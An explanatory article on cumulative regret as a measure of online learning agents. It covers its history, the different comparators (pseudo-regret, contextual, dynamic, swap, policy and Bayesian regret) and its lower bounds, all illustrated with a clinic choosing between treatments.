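# Cumulative regret as a measure of online learning agents, and comparison with human decisions

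## Sequential decisions and the idea of regret

Cumulative regret is the total reward that a decision-maker gives up over a series of decisions by not always taking the best available action. Statisticians and computer scientists use it to score online learning agents, which make a sequence of decisions and change their behaviour as they see results. The measure grew out of statistical work in the early 1950s on how to choose when the facts are uncertain and how to run an experiment in which each step depends on the results so far.

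Suppose a clinic has two treatments, A and B, for the same illness, and at the start nobody knows which works better. Patients arrive one at a time, and each is treated before the next arrives. Each patient is one *round*. The *action* is the treatment the clinic gives, and the *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, here 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The *context* is what the clinic knows about the patient before treatment, such as age, test results and history. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every context. For example, a policy could give B to patients over sixty and A to everyone else, or it could choose the treatment for every patient by tossing a coin.

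If the twelfth patient takes A and recovers, the clinic learns a little about A and nothing about B. It will never find out whether that patient would also have recovered on B. This is called *bandit feedback*, meaning that the agent sees only the reward of the action it chose. A weather forecaster gets much more information, because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, and the forecaster can work out afterwards how every rival forecast would have scored.

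### Learning and treating at the same time

Suppose that A cures 70% of patients and B cures 50%, though the clinic doesn't know this. A natural rule is to try each treatment once and then always give the one with the better average so far. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the first patient on A fails to recover and the first patient on B recovers. A's average is then zero, while B's can never fall to zero because it includes a success, so the clinic gives B to every later patient. The mistake is never corrected because the clinic collects no more data on A.

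The opposite rule alternates between A and B indefinitely. It produces very accurate estimates of both cure rates, but it keeps giving half the patients the worse treatment long after the estimates show which one that is.

The two competing aims are usually called *exploration* (trying actions to learn about them) and *exploitation* (using the action that looks best). They conflict because each patient can take only one treatment. An agent that never explores may settle on the wrong action, and one that never stops exploring wastes what it has learned. Ordinary experiments mostly avoid the conflict by running the trial first and then announcing which treatment did best. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), the statistician Herbert Robbins posed a contrasting problem in which only the sum of the rewards collected along the way counts, with no hypothesis to test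 or difference to estimate at the end.

### The formula

Write μ(a) for the true average reward of action a, μ* for the largest of these averages, and a_t for the action taken in round t. The cumulative regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σ [μ* − μ(a_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

In the clinic μ* is 0.7, since A is the better treatment. Here are six patients:

| Round | Treatment | Recovered? | μ* − μ(a_t) | Regret so far |
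|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | yes | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | B | yes | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | B | no | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | A | yes | 0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | A | yes | 0 | 0.6 |

Six patients on A would produce 4.2 recoveries on average, while three on A and three on B produce 3.6. The regret R(6) is the difference, 0.6.

The first two rows show that regret depends on which treatment the clinic chose, not on whether the patient recovered. The patient in round 1 did not recover, but the regret is zero because the clinic gave the better treatment. In round 2 the clinic gave the worse treatment, so the regret went up even though the patient recovered. This measure is called *pseudo-regret* because it is computed from true averages. *Realised regret* uses the rewards actually drawn, so it also reflects luck.

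Another way to calculate the same regret is to multiply the number of times the agent used each inferior action by that action's gap from the best, then add the results. B has a gap of 0.2 and the clinic used it three times, which again gives 0.6. This method makes longer runs easy to calculate. Over 1,000 patients, the alternating rule uses B 500 times and has a regret of 100, which means 100 lost recoveries on average. In the unlucky case where the "better average so far" rule chooses B for every patient from the third onward, it uses B 999 times and has a regret of 199.8.

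### Bandits, contexts and consequences

The clinic as described so far is a *multi-armed bandit*: the same few actions are available in every round, each has a fixed average reward, and nothing the agent does changes what comes later. The name comes from an imaginary slot machine with several arms. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, explain that an ordinary slot machine is called a one-armed bandit because it takes people's money as effectively as a human bandit. They describe a long line of patients, with several treatments of unknown merit, as "a more worthy setting".

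If the clinic looks at each patient's context, such as age, before choosing a treatment, it faces a *contextual bandit*. The best treatment may differ from patient to patient, so the shortfall in each round is calculated from the average rewards for patients with the same context. If A is better for the young and B for the old, a clinic that gives everybody A adds to its regret with every old patient, even if A is better overall.

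Both versions assume that today's choice does not affect tomorrow's patient. This assumption fails for chronic illness, where what a doctor prescribes at the first visit affects the same patient's condition at the second. This is a *multi-step problem*. Subtracting rewards visit by visit can be badly misleading, because an operation may look terrible for a month but help for ten years, so whole courses of treatment have to be compared. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which assumes that a limited set of facts about the present state sums up everything relevant in the history. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats bandits and contextual bandits as variations on that setting.

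### Where the measure came from

The subtraction that defines regret is older than its use for learning agents. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a theory of decisions under uncertainty based on the cautious rule of choosing the action whose worst case is least bad. Leonard Savage reviewed the theory in an article, *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), and then at length in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, reissued as Savage (1972). He argued that the rule depends on what "bad" means.

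Savage's example is a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit, whatever its condition. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Suppose, for illustration, that a test identifies the ladder's condition correctly 95% of the time. If the ladder is defective, following the test costs 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 on average, while throwing the ladder away without testing costs only 1. A cautious rule that judges outcomes by income and picks the option with the best worst case therefore throws the ladder away. It would do so for any test short of a perfect one, which Savage found absurd.

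Regret measures each choice against the best that anyone could have done given the ladder's true condition. Throwing away a sound ladder falls 2 units short, because it loses 1 where using the ladder would have gained 1. Trusting the test falls at most 0.45 units short on average, from a 5% chance of a 9-unit shortfall. The rule now favors trusting the test because the unavoidable loss from owning a defective ladder no longer counts against the person who has to deal with it. Regret is attractive for scoring agents for the same reason. A clinic with very sick patients will have poor results under any policy, and regret leaves that unavoidable part out of the score.

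According to Savage, Wald regarded this version as Savage's invention, while Savage thought Wald had more than foreshadowed it. Economists still use it for single decisions. In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2019) defines the regret of an action as the welfare lost relative to the best action in the true state of the world. Since the decision-maker doesn't know the true state, the *minimax-regret* rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Cumulative regret uses the same subtraction but adds up the shortfalls over an agent's repeated decisions in the actual state of the world.

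Savage called this quantity "loss" and objected to "regret" because it was "charged with emotion" and might suggest that the person eventually learns how large it is. Both objections are still reasonable. Regret in this sense is a computed shortfall that can exist without anyone feeling it. The clinic that locked onto B has a regret of 199.8 but may be perfectly satisfied, because it has seen B cure half its patients and has never seen A cure anyone.

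In a 1952 paper, Robbins studied repeated decisions without using the word "regret". He considered a player who repeatedly chooses between two coins of unknown bias and receives one dollar for every head. Under one rule he studied, the player keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail. Robbins subtracted this rule's long-run earnings per toss from those of a player who knows which coin is better, and called the difference the loss per toss due to ignorance. This loss is at most 17.2 cents, whatever the biases. Picking a coin at random and keeping it can lose as much as 50 cents per toss on average.

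In the clinic, Robbins's rule would keep a treatment after a recovery and switch after a failure. In the long run it gives B to 37.5% of patients, for a loss of about 75 recoveries per thousand patients. This is only modestly better than alternating. The rule's weakness is that it considers only the last result, so even after ten thousand patients, a single failure on A sends the next patient to B.

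So Robbins asked whether any rule could bring the loss per toss down to zero in the long run, and found one. The rule reserves certain rounds for each coin in advance and makes them increasingly rare (for example, rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on for one coin, and 2, 20, 200 and so on for the other). In every other round, it uses the coin with the better average so far. The reserved rounds never stop, so a run of bad luck cannot lock the rule into the worse coin for good, and they become so rare that the loss they add per toss shrinks to zero. The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of Robbins, treats this as the start of a research area that has remained active.

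James Hannan, who had studied under Robbins, arrived at the idea of regret differently, by studying repeated games. His 1957 paper, "Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play", concerns a player who repeatedly plays the same game against the same opponent. The opponent can do anything, so there are no fixed average rewards to compare with. According to *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he instead compared the player's average result with that of the best possible reply to the overall mix of moves the opponent had made, which is the best single action in hindsight.

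Always giving the best reply to the opponent's past record fails against some sequences of moves, as Li notes in a Michigan State University thesis on such strategies. In Hannan's strategy, the player instead replies to a randomly disturbed version of the record. This guarantees a property now called Hannan consistency, which the economists Hart and Mas-Colell describe as having no regret in the long run. The method can also be used to choose among weather forecasters. Hardly anyone noticed the result until computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered it in the 1990s.

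Lai and Robbins apply the word "regret" to the bandit problem, defining it as n times μ* minus the expected total reward after n rounds. This is the formula above, averaged over the possible runs of the agent. The change from loss per round to total loss matters because a loss per round that shrinks to zero can still add up to a large total. They prove that for any rule that does well whichever action is best, the total must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

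### When nobody knows the best action

Every calculation so far has used μ*. We could fill in the table because the example gave both cure rates, and a researcher who simulates a clinic knows the rates because they chose them. A real clinic doesn't know them. It could let an agent treat patients and watch what happens, but *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) points out that learning by trial and error can be expensive or risky when the stakes are high. Even then, the clinic couldn't tell from the agent's own results how well the best possible policy would have done.

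The clinic often does have an archive that records the context, the treatment a doctor chose and the outcome for each of several thousand past patients. Each entry is a *logged decision*. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish online learning, in which an agent tries out policies itself and observes the results, from off-policy learning, in which it works from data that someone else's behaviour produced. Learning from the archive is off-policy. Like all bandit feedback, the archive has no record of how any patient would have done on the other treatment. The doctors also had reasons for their choices, some of which they may never have written down.

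Replacing μ* with the doctors' performance would measure whether the agent would have done better than they did, which differs from regret because nobody has shown that the doctors chose well. It is also unclear whether the archive contains enough information to make this comparison. The remaining problem is to find a substitute for μ* when its value is unknown and the only data are a record of what people did.

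## Choosing the optimum that regret is measured against

The *comparator* in a regret calculation is the action, policy or person used as the standard. In the clinic, it was the treatment with the better average cure rate. Researchers use several other comparators and may call any of them "optimal", but the same decisions can have a different regret against each one.

Now suppose A cures 60% of patients and B cures 50%. Five patients arrive, and the agent gives them B, B, A, A and A. The table shows how each patient would have done on either treatment, which we could know only in a simulation.

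| Round | Reward on A | Reward on B | Agent's choice | Agent's reward | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | | 2 | 5 |

Write r_t(a) for the reward that action a would have earned in round t, and a* for the action with the highest average reward, which is A. There are at least four ways to calculate the agent's regret:

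| Comparator | Formula | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best action on average, scored by average rewards (pseudo-regret) | Σ [μ* − μ(a_t)] | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Best action on average, scored by drawn rewards | Σ [r_t(a*) − r_t(a_t)] | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Best single action in hindsight | max_a Σ r_t(a) − Σ r_t(a_t) | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Best action in each round | Σ [max_a r_t(a) − r_t(a_t)] | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The last three are forms of realised regret because they use the rewards in the first table. The 0 means that giving A to all five patients would have cured as many as the agent did. The 1 means that giving them all B would have cured one more, even though B is the worse treatment on average. The 3 is the number of extra patients who would have recovered if someone had known every outcome in advance and chosen treatments accordingly.

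*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) distinguishes the best action "in foresight", which a person would pick knowing only the averages, from the best action in hindsight, which a person would pick after seeing all the results. Here the two actions are different treatments. Over a long run with a clear gap between the averages, they are nearly always the same, but the regret measured against each can still differ because the rewards include luck.

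### How luck gets into the comparator

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes two ways to average regret over many possible runs. Expected regret compares each run with the action that turned out best in that run, then averages the shortfalls. Pseudo-regret compares every run with the same action, the one with the highest average reward across runs. Pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret, because the best action in each run earns at least as much in that run as any single action used for all of them.

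The difference is easiest to see when every action has the same average reward, as in an exercise by Slivkins where each averages one half. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients, and a patient's recovery on one is independent of their recovery on the other. Any agent will cure about 500 of 1,000 patients, with a pseudo-regret of zero. But if each treatment were given to all 1,000, one would usually cure more by chance, and the better of the two would cure about 509 on average. The expected regret against the best single treatment in hindsight is therefore about 9.

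The round-by-round optimum is much higher. At least one of the two treatments would have worked for three quarters of the patients, so the optimum is 750 recoveries and the regret is about 250. With ten such treatments, the regret would be about 24 against the best single treatment and 499 against the best treatment in each round. An agent that knew every cure rate exactly would have the same regret. The regret also keeps growing as patients arrive, so a reader could easily mistake it for a failure to learn.

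Random fluctuations in a total over n rounds are typically about √n, so in general nobody can prove a limit on expected regret that grows more slowly than that. Good agents can, however, keep pseudo-regret to the logarithmic growth that Lai and Robbins studied. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi therefore use pseudo-regret when rewards are random but their averages are stable.

Authors name the versions of regret differently, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Slivkins uses "realized regret" for the sum of average gaps in a single run, which many others call "pseudo-regret". Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi reserve "pseudo-regret" for a figure that also averages over the agent's own choices.

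### Different optima for different patients

Some of what looks like luck may come from differences between patients that the clinic could have seen. Let μ(a|x) be the average reward of action a for patients with context x. Regret against the best action for each context is

R(T) = Σ [max_a μ(a|x_t) − μ(a_t|x_t)].

Suppose half the patients are young and half are old. Treatment A cures 80% of the young and 40% of the old, while treatment B cures 50% of the young and 60% of the old. Overall, A cures 60% and B cures 55%, so a clinic that gives everyone A has no regret against the best single treatment. Over 1,000 patients it cures 600, but giving A to the young and B to the old would cure 700, so its regret against the best action for each context is 100 cures.

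This optimum depends on what counts as context. If the clinic also recorded kidney function, and the treatments worked differently in patients with poor kidneys, the best policy would cure more people, so the same decisions would have higher regret. Two regret figures are comparable only if they use the same contexts. Some information may never be recorded, and Bareinboim and colleagues study policies that also take into account what the decision-maker first intended to do.

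With many contexts, no agent can learn the best action for each one separately. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient make more than a million possible contexts, and the clinic might never see the same one twice. A common solution is to compare the agent with the best policy in a restricted class Π, such as all decision trees of a certain size or all rules that add up a weighted score. If μ(π) is the average reward of policy π over the patients who arrive, the formula becomes

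R_Π(T) = T × max_{π in Π} μ(π) − Σ μ(a_t|x_t).

The restriction makes useful guarantees possible. Slivkins describes an algorithm, Exp4, whose regret limit depends on the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. With two treatments, 10,000 patients and 1,000 policies, his formula limits its expected regret to about 1,300 recoveries. The corresponding limit for learning each of a million contexts separately exceeds the number of patients, so it guarantees nothing.

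But a restricted class of policies can make a poor agent look good. Suppose the class contains only "A for everyone" and "B for everyone", and the agent gives B to 50 of the 500 old patients and A to everyone else. It cures 610 patients on average, 10 more than the best policy in the class, so its regret is −10. It still cures 90 fewer than a clinic that chooses treatments by age.

Slivkins writes regret against the full optimum as regret against the restricted comparator plus the comparator's own shortfall. In this example, the total is −10 + 100 = 90. A published regret figure usually includes only the first term, here −10. If the data allow it, an evaluator can judge whether the shortfall is large by calculating how much a richer class of policies would have earned on the same cases.

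### When regret is negative

Regret can't be negative if the comparator is at least as good as the agent in every round. This holds for pseudo-regret against the best action on average or the best action for each context, and for realised regret against the best action in each round.

Other forms of regret can be negative because of luck. If the agent in the five-round example had given B to everyone, it would have earned 3, while A would have earned 2, so its realised regret would have been −1. Its pseudo-regret would have been 0.5, since it chose the worse treatment every time. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) use a definition of this kind in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*. Their comparator is the policy with the best average performance in a class, but they score both it and the agent by the losses actually drawn, so a negative figure may only mean that the agent was lucky.

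Regret can also be negative because the agent has options the comparator lacks. An agent that played A, B, B, A, B in the example would earn 5, and its regret against the best single action would be −2. Over five rounds that is almost certainly luck, but negative regret over thousands of rounds could mean that the agent had found a pattern that no fixed action can exploit.

### Rewards that change over time

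Suppose antibiotic A cures 70% of the first 500 patients but only 40% of the next 500, because bacteria have become resistant to it. Antibiotic B cures 50% throughout. Assume the resistance arises outside the clinic, regardless of what the clinic prescribes. Over all 1,000 patients, A cures 550 on average and B cures 500, so A is the best single treatment. An agent that always gives A has zero regret against that treatment, although it gives the worse drug to the last 500 patients. An agent that switches to B after the first 500 patients cures 600 on average, so its regret is −50.

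A better comparator here is the action with the highest average reward at the time. Writing μ_t(a) for the average reward of action a in round t, the regret is

R(T) = Σ [max_a μ_t(a) − μ_t(a_t)].

The agent that kept giving A now has a regret of 50, and the one that switched has none. Because the formula uses averages, it reflects the real change in A but ignores the luck of individual patients. Slivkins calls regret against the best current action *dynamic regret*. His basic definition uses each round's actual costs, so with random outcomes it brings back the noise described above. Evaluators who report dynamic regret should therefore say whether they used averages or actual outcomes.

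*Shifting regret* is a compromise that compares the agent with the best sequence of actions that switches at most S times. In the five-round example, the best sequence earns 3 with no switches, 4 with one switch (A once, then B), and 5 with three. The agent's regret rises from 1 to 2 to 3 because allowing more switches lets the comparator fit more of the noise. An evaluator should fix S beforehand, based on how often conditions could plausibly change.

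An agent can also have zero regret against the best single action because no single action earned much. The course slides *How to judge policy performance?* compare two reward tables in which an agent makes the same six choices. In both, the agent earns 1, and choosing the best action in every round would earn 6. In one table every action pays exactly once, so no fixed action beats the agent and its regret is 0. In the other, one action pays in four of the six rounds, so the agent's regret is 3.

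Even a good agent's dynamic regret may grow steadily. If the averages drift a little in every round, the agent has to keep checking the alternatives for as long as it runs. Slivkins explains that it then loses a roughly constant amount per round, and that the aim is to make this amount small. If the averages change only a few times, the agent's average loss per round can shrink towards zero over a long run.

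### When an opponent sets the rewards

Sometimes there are no fixed averages to use. A bank that checks payments for fraud faces criminals who choose their methods to evade its checks, so its past results may be a poor guide to the next payment. Researchers call such a setting *adversarial* and usually measure regret against Hannan's comparator, the best single action in hindsight.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves that a deterministic agent can fail to meet even this standard. An opponent who knows the agent's rule can predict its next action, give that action a reward of 0 and give every other action 1, so the agent never earns anything. The agent must choose at least one action in no more than half of the rounds, and playing that action every round would have earned at least half the maximum.

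An agent that chooses at random can do much better. Hartline describes the exponential-weights algorithm, which makes an action more likely each time it yields a high reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, its expected regret per round is at most 2√(ln k / n) for k actions and n rounds, or about 0.017 for two actions and 10,000 rounds. This bound assumes that the agent sees every action's reward after each round, so it doesn't apply directly to bandit feedback.

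No agent could achieve anything similar against the best action in each round. Suppose the opponent tosses a coin in every round to decide which of two actions gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. The best action always gives 1, while any agent receives one half on average. The expected regret stays at 0.5 per round however long the agent plays, and it is the same for good and bad agents.

*Swap regret* is a stricter standard than the best single action, and researchers use it mainly for games. It compares the agent with an altered version of its own play, in which a fixed rule replaces every A with one action and every B with another:

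R_swap(T) = max_φ Σ r_t(φ(a_t)) − Σ r_t(a_t),

where φ is the replacement rule. Since φ may replace everything with the same action, swap regret is at least as large as regret against the best single action. According to Hartline, the difference matters when an opponent tries to exploit the agent. A clever opponent can gain more from some agents with low hindsight regret than it could by committing to one fixed strategy. Agents with low swap regret prevent this.

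### When the agent's actions change later rewards

The hindsight comparator makes sense if the opponent settles all the rewards in advance. In that case, any bound on pseudo-regret that holds for every possible choice of rewards also bounds expected regret, according to *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016). This doesn't necessarily hold if the opponent reacts to the agent's actions. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call regret "ambiguous" in that situation, because the agent might have faced different rewards if it had played one action throughout.

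Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose *policy regret* as a solution. Let r_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the reward in round t after the whole sequence of actions up to that point. For a single run, the two measures are:

Standard regret = max_a Σ r_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a) − Σ r_t(a_1, …, a_t)

Policy regret = max_a Σ r_t(a, …, a) − Σ r_t(a_1, …, a_t)

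Standard regret replaces the agent's current action with the comparator's but keeps the agent's actual history, so the opponent is still assumed to have responded to the agent's real actions. Policy regret replaces the history as well, so the comparator gets the rewards that would have followed from its own actions. If the agent chooses at random, both formulas average over its choices.

Suppose an agent sets prices in a new shop for 1,000 days. If the price is high on opening day, customers never return, whatever the shop charges later. If it is low, they keep coming and the shop earns 1 a day at any price. The agent charges a high price on opening day, earning 1 that day and nothing afterwards. Its standard regret is 0, because a low price would also have earned 1 on the first day and nothing on each later day, when the customers had already gone. Its policy regret is 999, because a low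 price from the beginning would have earned 1,000.

Arora and colleagues use the same construction to prove that no agent can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. For any agent, there is an opponent that permanently punishes, without warning, an opening action the agent sometimes takes. They also point out that an agent can reduce its standard regret by making the alternatives worse. If some action makes the opponent give every action the worst possible result in the next round, an agent can repeat that action indefinitely with almost no regret. They write that such an agent is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) agrees that standard regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who reacts.

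The agent can do better if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. It can then repeat each action for a block of rounds and learn only from the block's average reward. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only that action, so the rewards are the same as if the agent had always played it. Learning is slower because the agent updates only once per block. Arora and colleagues show that this method turns an algorithm whose standard regret grows like T^(1/2) into one whose policy regret grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give a policy regret of 10,000, compared with a standard regret of 1,000 for the original algorithm.

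Calculating policy regret exactly requires rerunning the whole history under each alternative. This is possible in a simulator, but a log records only how the world responded to the actions people took.

### Courses of treatment

The same problem occurs within the care of a single patient, because one visit affects the next. If each patient's treatment has a beginning and an end, it forms an *episode*, and the comparator is the policy with the highest average reward over a whole episode. Let V(π, s) be the average total reward of policy π in an episode that starts in state s. If the agent uses policy π_k for patient k, who starts in state s_k, the regret over K patients is

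R(K) = Σ [max_π V(π, s_k) − V(π_k, s_k)], summed over k = 1, …, K.

Suppose an operation scores −2 at the first visit and 10 at the second, while painkillers score 1 at both. At the first visit, painkillers score 3 points more than the operation. Over the whole episode, the operation scores 8 and painkillers score 2, so an agent that gives painkillers has a regret of 6 per patient, or 300 over 50 patients.

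In this setting, as Arora and colleagues note, the comparator is usually the best of all rules that assign an action to each state, not just the best constant action. With three treatments and four states, there are 81 such rules, compared with three constant ones. The formula also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect the next patient. If the clinic's own prescriptions breed resistant bacteria, adding up regret patient by patient misses the harm to later patients, so the comparison has to cover the whole sequence, as policy regret does.

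### Averaging over possible worlds

Someone designing an agent may not know which environment it will face. *Bayesian regret* starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each possible environment, and averages the agent's regret over all of them:

BR(T) = Σ_w P(w) × E[R(T) in environment w].

Bayesian regret still compares the agent with the best action in each environment. Suppose there is a 90% chance that A is better than B by 0.2 and a 10% chance that B is better by 0.2. An agent that gives A to all 1,000 patients has a regret of 0 in the first case and 200 in the second, so its Bayesian regret is 20. This low score comes entirely from the prior, since the agent has learned nothing. If both cases were equally likely, its Bayesian regret would be 100.

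Slivkins points out that a limit on regret that holds in every environment is also a limit on Bayesian regret. The reverse isn't true, as the 200 in this example shows. Bayesian regret is useful for comparing designs if the prior is realistic, but a low value doesn't rule out high regret in an environment that the designer thought unlikely.

### Matching the comparator to the setting

An evaluator should choose the comparator before seeing the results and report it with the regret figure.

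| Setting | Suitable comparator | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stable averages, no contexts | Best action on average, scored by pseudo-regret | Drawn rewards add luck to the score |
| Stable averages, few contexts | Best action for each context | The optimum changes if the recorded contexts change |
| Stable averages, many contexts | Best policy in a stated class | The whole class may be poor |
| Changing averages | Best action on average at each time, or best sequence with a stated number of changes | A single fixed action may be too easy to beat, and a round-by-round optimum from drawn rewards includes noise |
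| Adversarial, rewards fixed in advance | Best single action in hindsight | Low regret may only mean that every fixed action did badly |
| Adversarial, opponent reacts | Best constant action replayed from the start (policy regret) | The calculation needs a simulator or strong assumptions |
| Multi-step, separate episodes | Best policy over a whole episode | Visit-by-visit scores miss delayed effects |

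## What a cumulative regret figure shows and what it hides

An evaluator who has chosen a comparator still has to decide whether to measure regret or use an alternative, such as testing only the agent's final policy. The textbook section *Evaluating RL Algorithms* explains that the choice depends on how people will use the agent. If it can learn safely beforehand, the final policy may matter most. If it has to learn on the job, it may never be able to stop exploring, so the rewards it earns along the way matter more. Cumulative regret suits an agent that learns on the job because it counts the mistakes the agent makes while learning.

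Regret also leaves out losses that nobody could avoid, as with Savage's ladder. Suppose a clinic treats 10,000 patients, and treatment A cures 60% while treatment B cures 50%. Choosing at random cures 5,500 on average. In a second clinic with the same number of sicker patients, where A cures 20% and B cures 10%, choosing at random cures only 1,500. The regret is 500 in both clinics, since half the patients in each got a treatment that was 10 percentage points worse. Within one clinic, an agent with lower average regret also cures more patients on average, because every agent's total is subtracted from the same benchmark, the average number of cures from always using A. In the first clinic that benchmark is 6,000, but a reader given only the total of 5,500 cures can't tell how far the agent fell short of it.

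Researchers have also proved limits on how low regret can be, so a regret figure can show how much room for improvement is left in the simulated tasks they use to test current agents.

### The gap decomposition

Write Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a) for the *gap* of action a, and N_a(T) for the number of times the agent used a in T rounds. Grouping the rounds by action gives the earlier shortcut as a formula:

R(T) = Σ_t Δ(a_t) = Σ_a Δ(a) × N_a(T).

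The counts vary from run to run, because they depend on luck and on any random choices the agent makes. Averaging over runs gives

E[R(T)] = Σ_a Δ(a) × E[N_a(T)].

The best action has a gap of zero, so choosing it adds nothing to regret. In the clinic, regret is 0.1 times the number of patients who got B, so a regret of 45 means that 450 patients got B. With more than two treatments, the same total can come from different mistakes. A regret of 50 could mean 500 uses of a treatment that is 0.1 worse than the best, or 100 uses of one that is 0.5 worse. Evaluators can remove this ambiguity by publishing how many times each treatment was used.

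The agent can't change the gaps, so it can reduce regret only by choosing worse actions less often. An action with a larger gap adds more regret each time the agent chooses it, but is easier to rule out. Actions with intermediate gaps can therefore add the most regret in total.

### Reading a regret curve

Regret is *linear* if it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and *sublinear* if the average regret per round, R(T)/T, shrinks towards zero. On a plot of regret against rounds, the slope at any point is how much the agent is losing per round. Dividing the slope by the gap gives the share of patients getting B. In the clinic, a slope of 0.05 means that half the patients are getting B, and a slope of 0.01 means that a tenth are.

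If the curve has a steady slope, the agent keeps making mistakes at the same rate, either because it hasn't learned or because it never reduces its exploration. If the curve flattens, the mistakes are becoming rarer. Regret that grows like √T doubles when the number of patients quadruples. Logarithmic regret grows more slowly, increasing by the same amount each time the number of patients grows tenfold.

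Sublinear regret is a long-run property, and it may not matter over the length of a real run. Suppose one agent gives B to a fixed 2% of patients, so its regret is 0.002 × T, and another has a regret of 2√T. After 10,000 patients, the first has a regret of 20 and the second 200. The sublinear agent has the higher regret until the millionth patient.

*Evaluating RL Algorithms* suggests similar ways to read a plot of cumulative reward. The final slope shows how good the agent's policy is once it has stabilized, and the lowest point shows how much reward the agent lost before it began to improve. The point where the curve crosses zero shows when the agent has recovered the reward it lost while learning or, on a plot of the agent's reward minus a person's, when its total reward matches the person's. The lowest point and the crossing are useful only if rewards can be negative and zero is a sensible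 standard.

The textbook also warns that results can vary greatly between runs of the same algorithm, so a fair comparison needs many runs. But averaging those runs can hide how they differ. If nine runs in ten have stopped using B and the tenth gives it to everyone, the average curve has a slope of 0.01, the same as if every run gave B to a tenth of its patients.

### How low regret can go

The logarithmic limit of Lai and Robbins, which covers any agent that does well whichever action is best, also comes with a constant. For each inferior action a, as T grows, the expected number of uses is at least about

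E[N_a(T)] ≈ ln T / KL(a, a*),

where a* is the best action. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much evidence each result from a provides, on average, that a is not as good as a*. For yes/no rewards with success rates p and q, it is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A rough argument explains the logarithm. After n patients have taken B, the chance that a treatment as good as A would have produced such poor results is about e^(−n × KL). Wrongly dismissing a good treatment could add regret for each of T patients, so the agent needs to reduce the chance of this mistake to about 1/T. This takes n = ln T / KL patients.

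In the clinic, KL(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204. The gap is 0.1, so the constant in front of ln T is 0.1 / 0.0204, or about 4.9. For 10,000 patients, ln T is about 9.2, which gives a regret of about 45, compared with 500 for choosing at random. In the clinic with sicker patients, the constant is 2.7 and the regret is about 25. So regret removes the general level of success from the score, but it still depends on how hard the treatments are to tell apart.

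The bound is *asymptotic*, so it describes growth as T becomes very large, not a minimum at any particular T. Suppose the clinic tests each treatment on 250 patients and then gives everyone else the one that did better. The clinic loses 25 cures during the test. B has about a 1.2% chance of doing better in the test, in which case the clinic loses another 950 cures over the remaining 9,500 patients. The average regret is about 36, which is below the Lai–Robbins figure of 45. The bound doesn't apply to this clinic because its 1.2% chance of a permanent mistake makes its average regret grow linearly. If the clinic continued, its average regret would pass the Lai–Robbins figure after about 20,000 patients.

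The formula can also give impossibly high figures. If A cured 51% of patients and B cured 50%, the formula would give a regret of about 460 for 10,000 patients, but giving B to every patient would lose only 100 cures.

A different limit applies to the worst case for a given T. *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (Xu, Zhang and Murphy, 2024) gives the best achievable rate as the square root of contexts × actions × rounds. With K actions and a single context, this is √(KT), or about 141 for two treatments and 10,000 patients, ignoring constants. Whatever agent the clinic uses, some pair of cure rates will produce a regret of roughly this size.

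The worst case comes from a gap that is small but not negligible. Telling two treatments apart takes about 1/Δ² patients, each adding up to Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. The regret also can't exceed Δ × T. These two amounts are equal when Δ is 1/√T. For 10,000 patients, that is a gap of 0.01, and both amounts are 100. The logarithmic bound grows more slowly because it keeps the cure rates fixed as T increases, while the √(KT) rate uses the cure rates that produce the most regret for each T.

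### Other ways to score the same agent

*Simple regret* measures only the quality of the final choice. Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022) define it in *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* as the average reward of the best policy minus that of the agent's learned policy, if people use the learned policy from then on.

*PAC* ("probably approximately correct") guarantees limit bad decisions without adding up the reward they lose. One kind requires the agent to find an action within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, in as few rounds as possible. Another limits the number of rounds in which the agent's action is more than ε worse than the best, also with probability at least 1 − δ.

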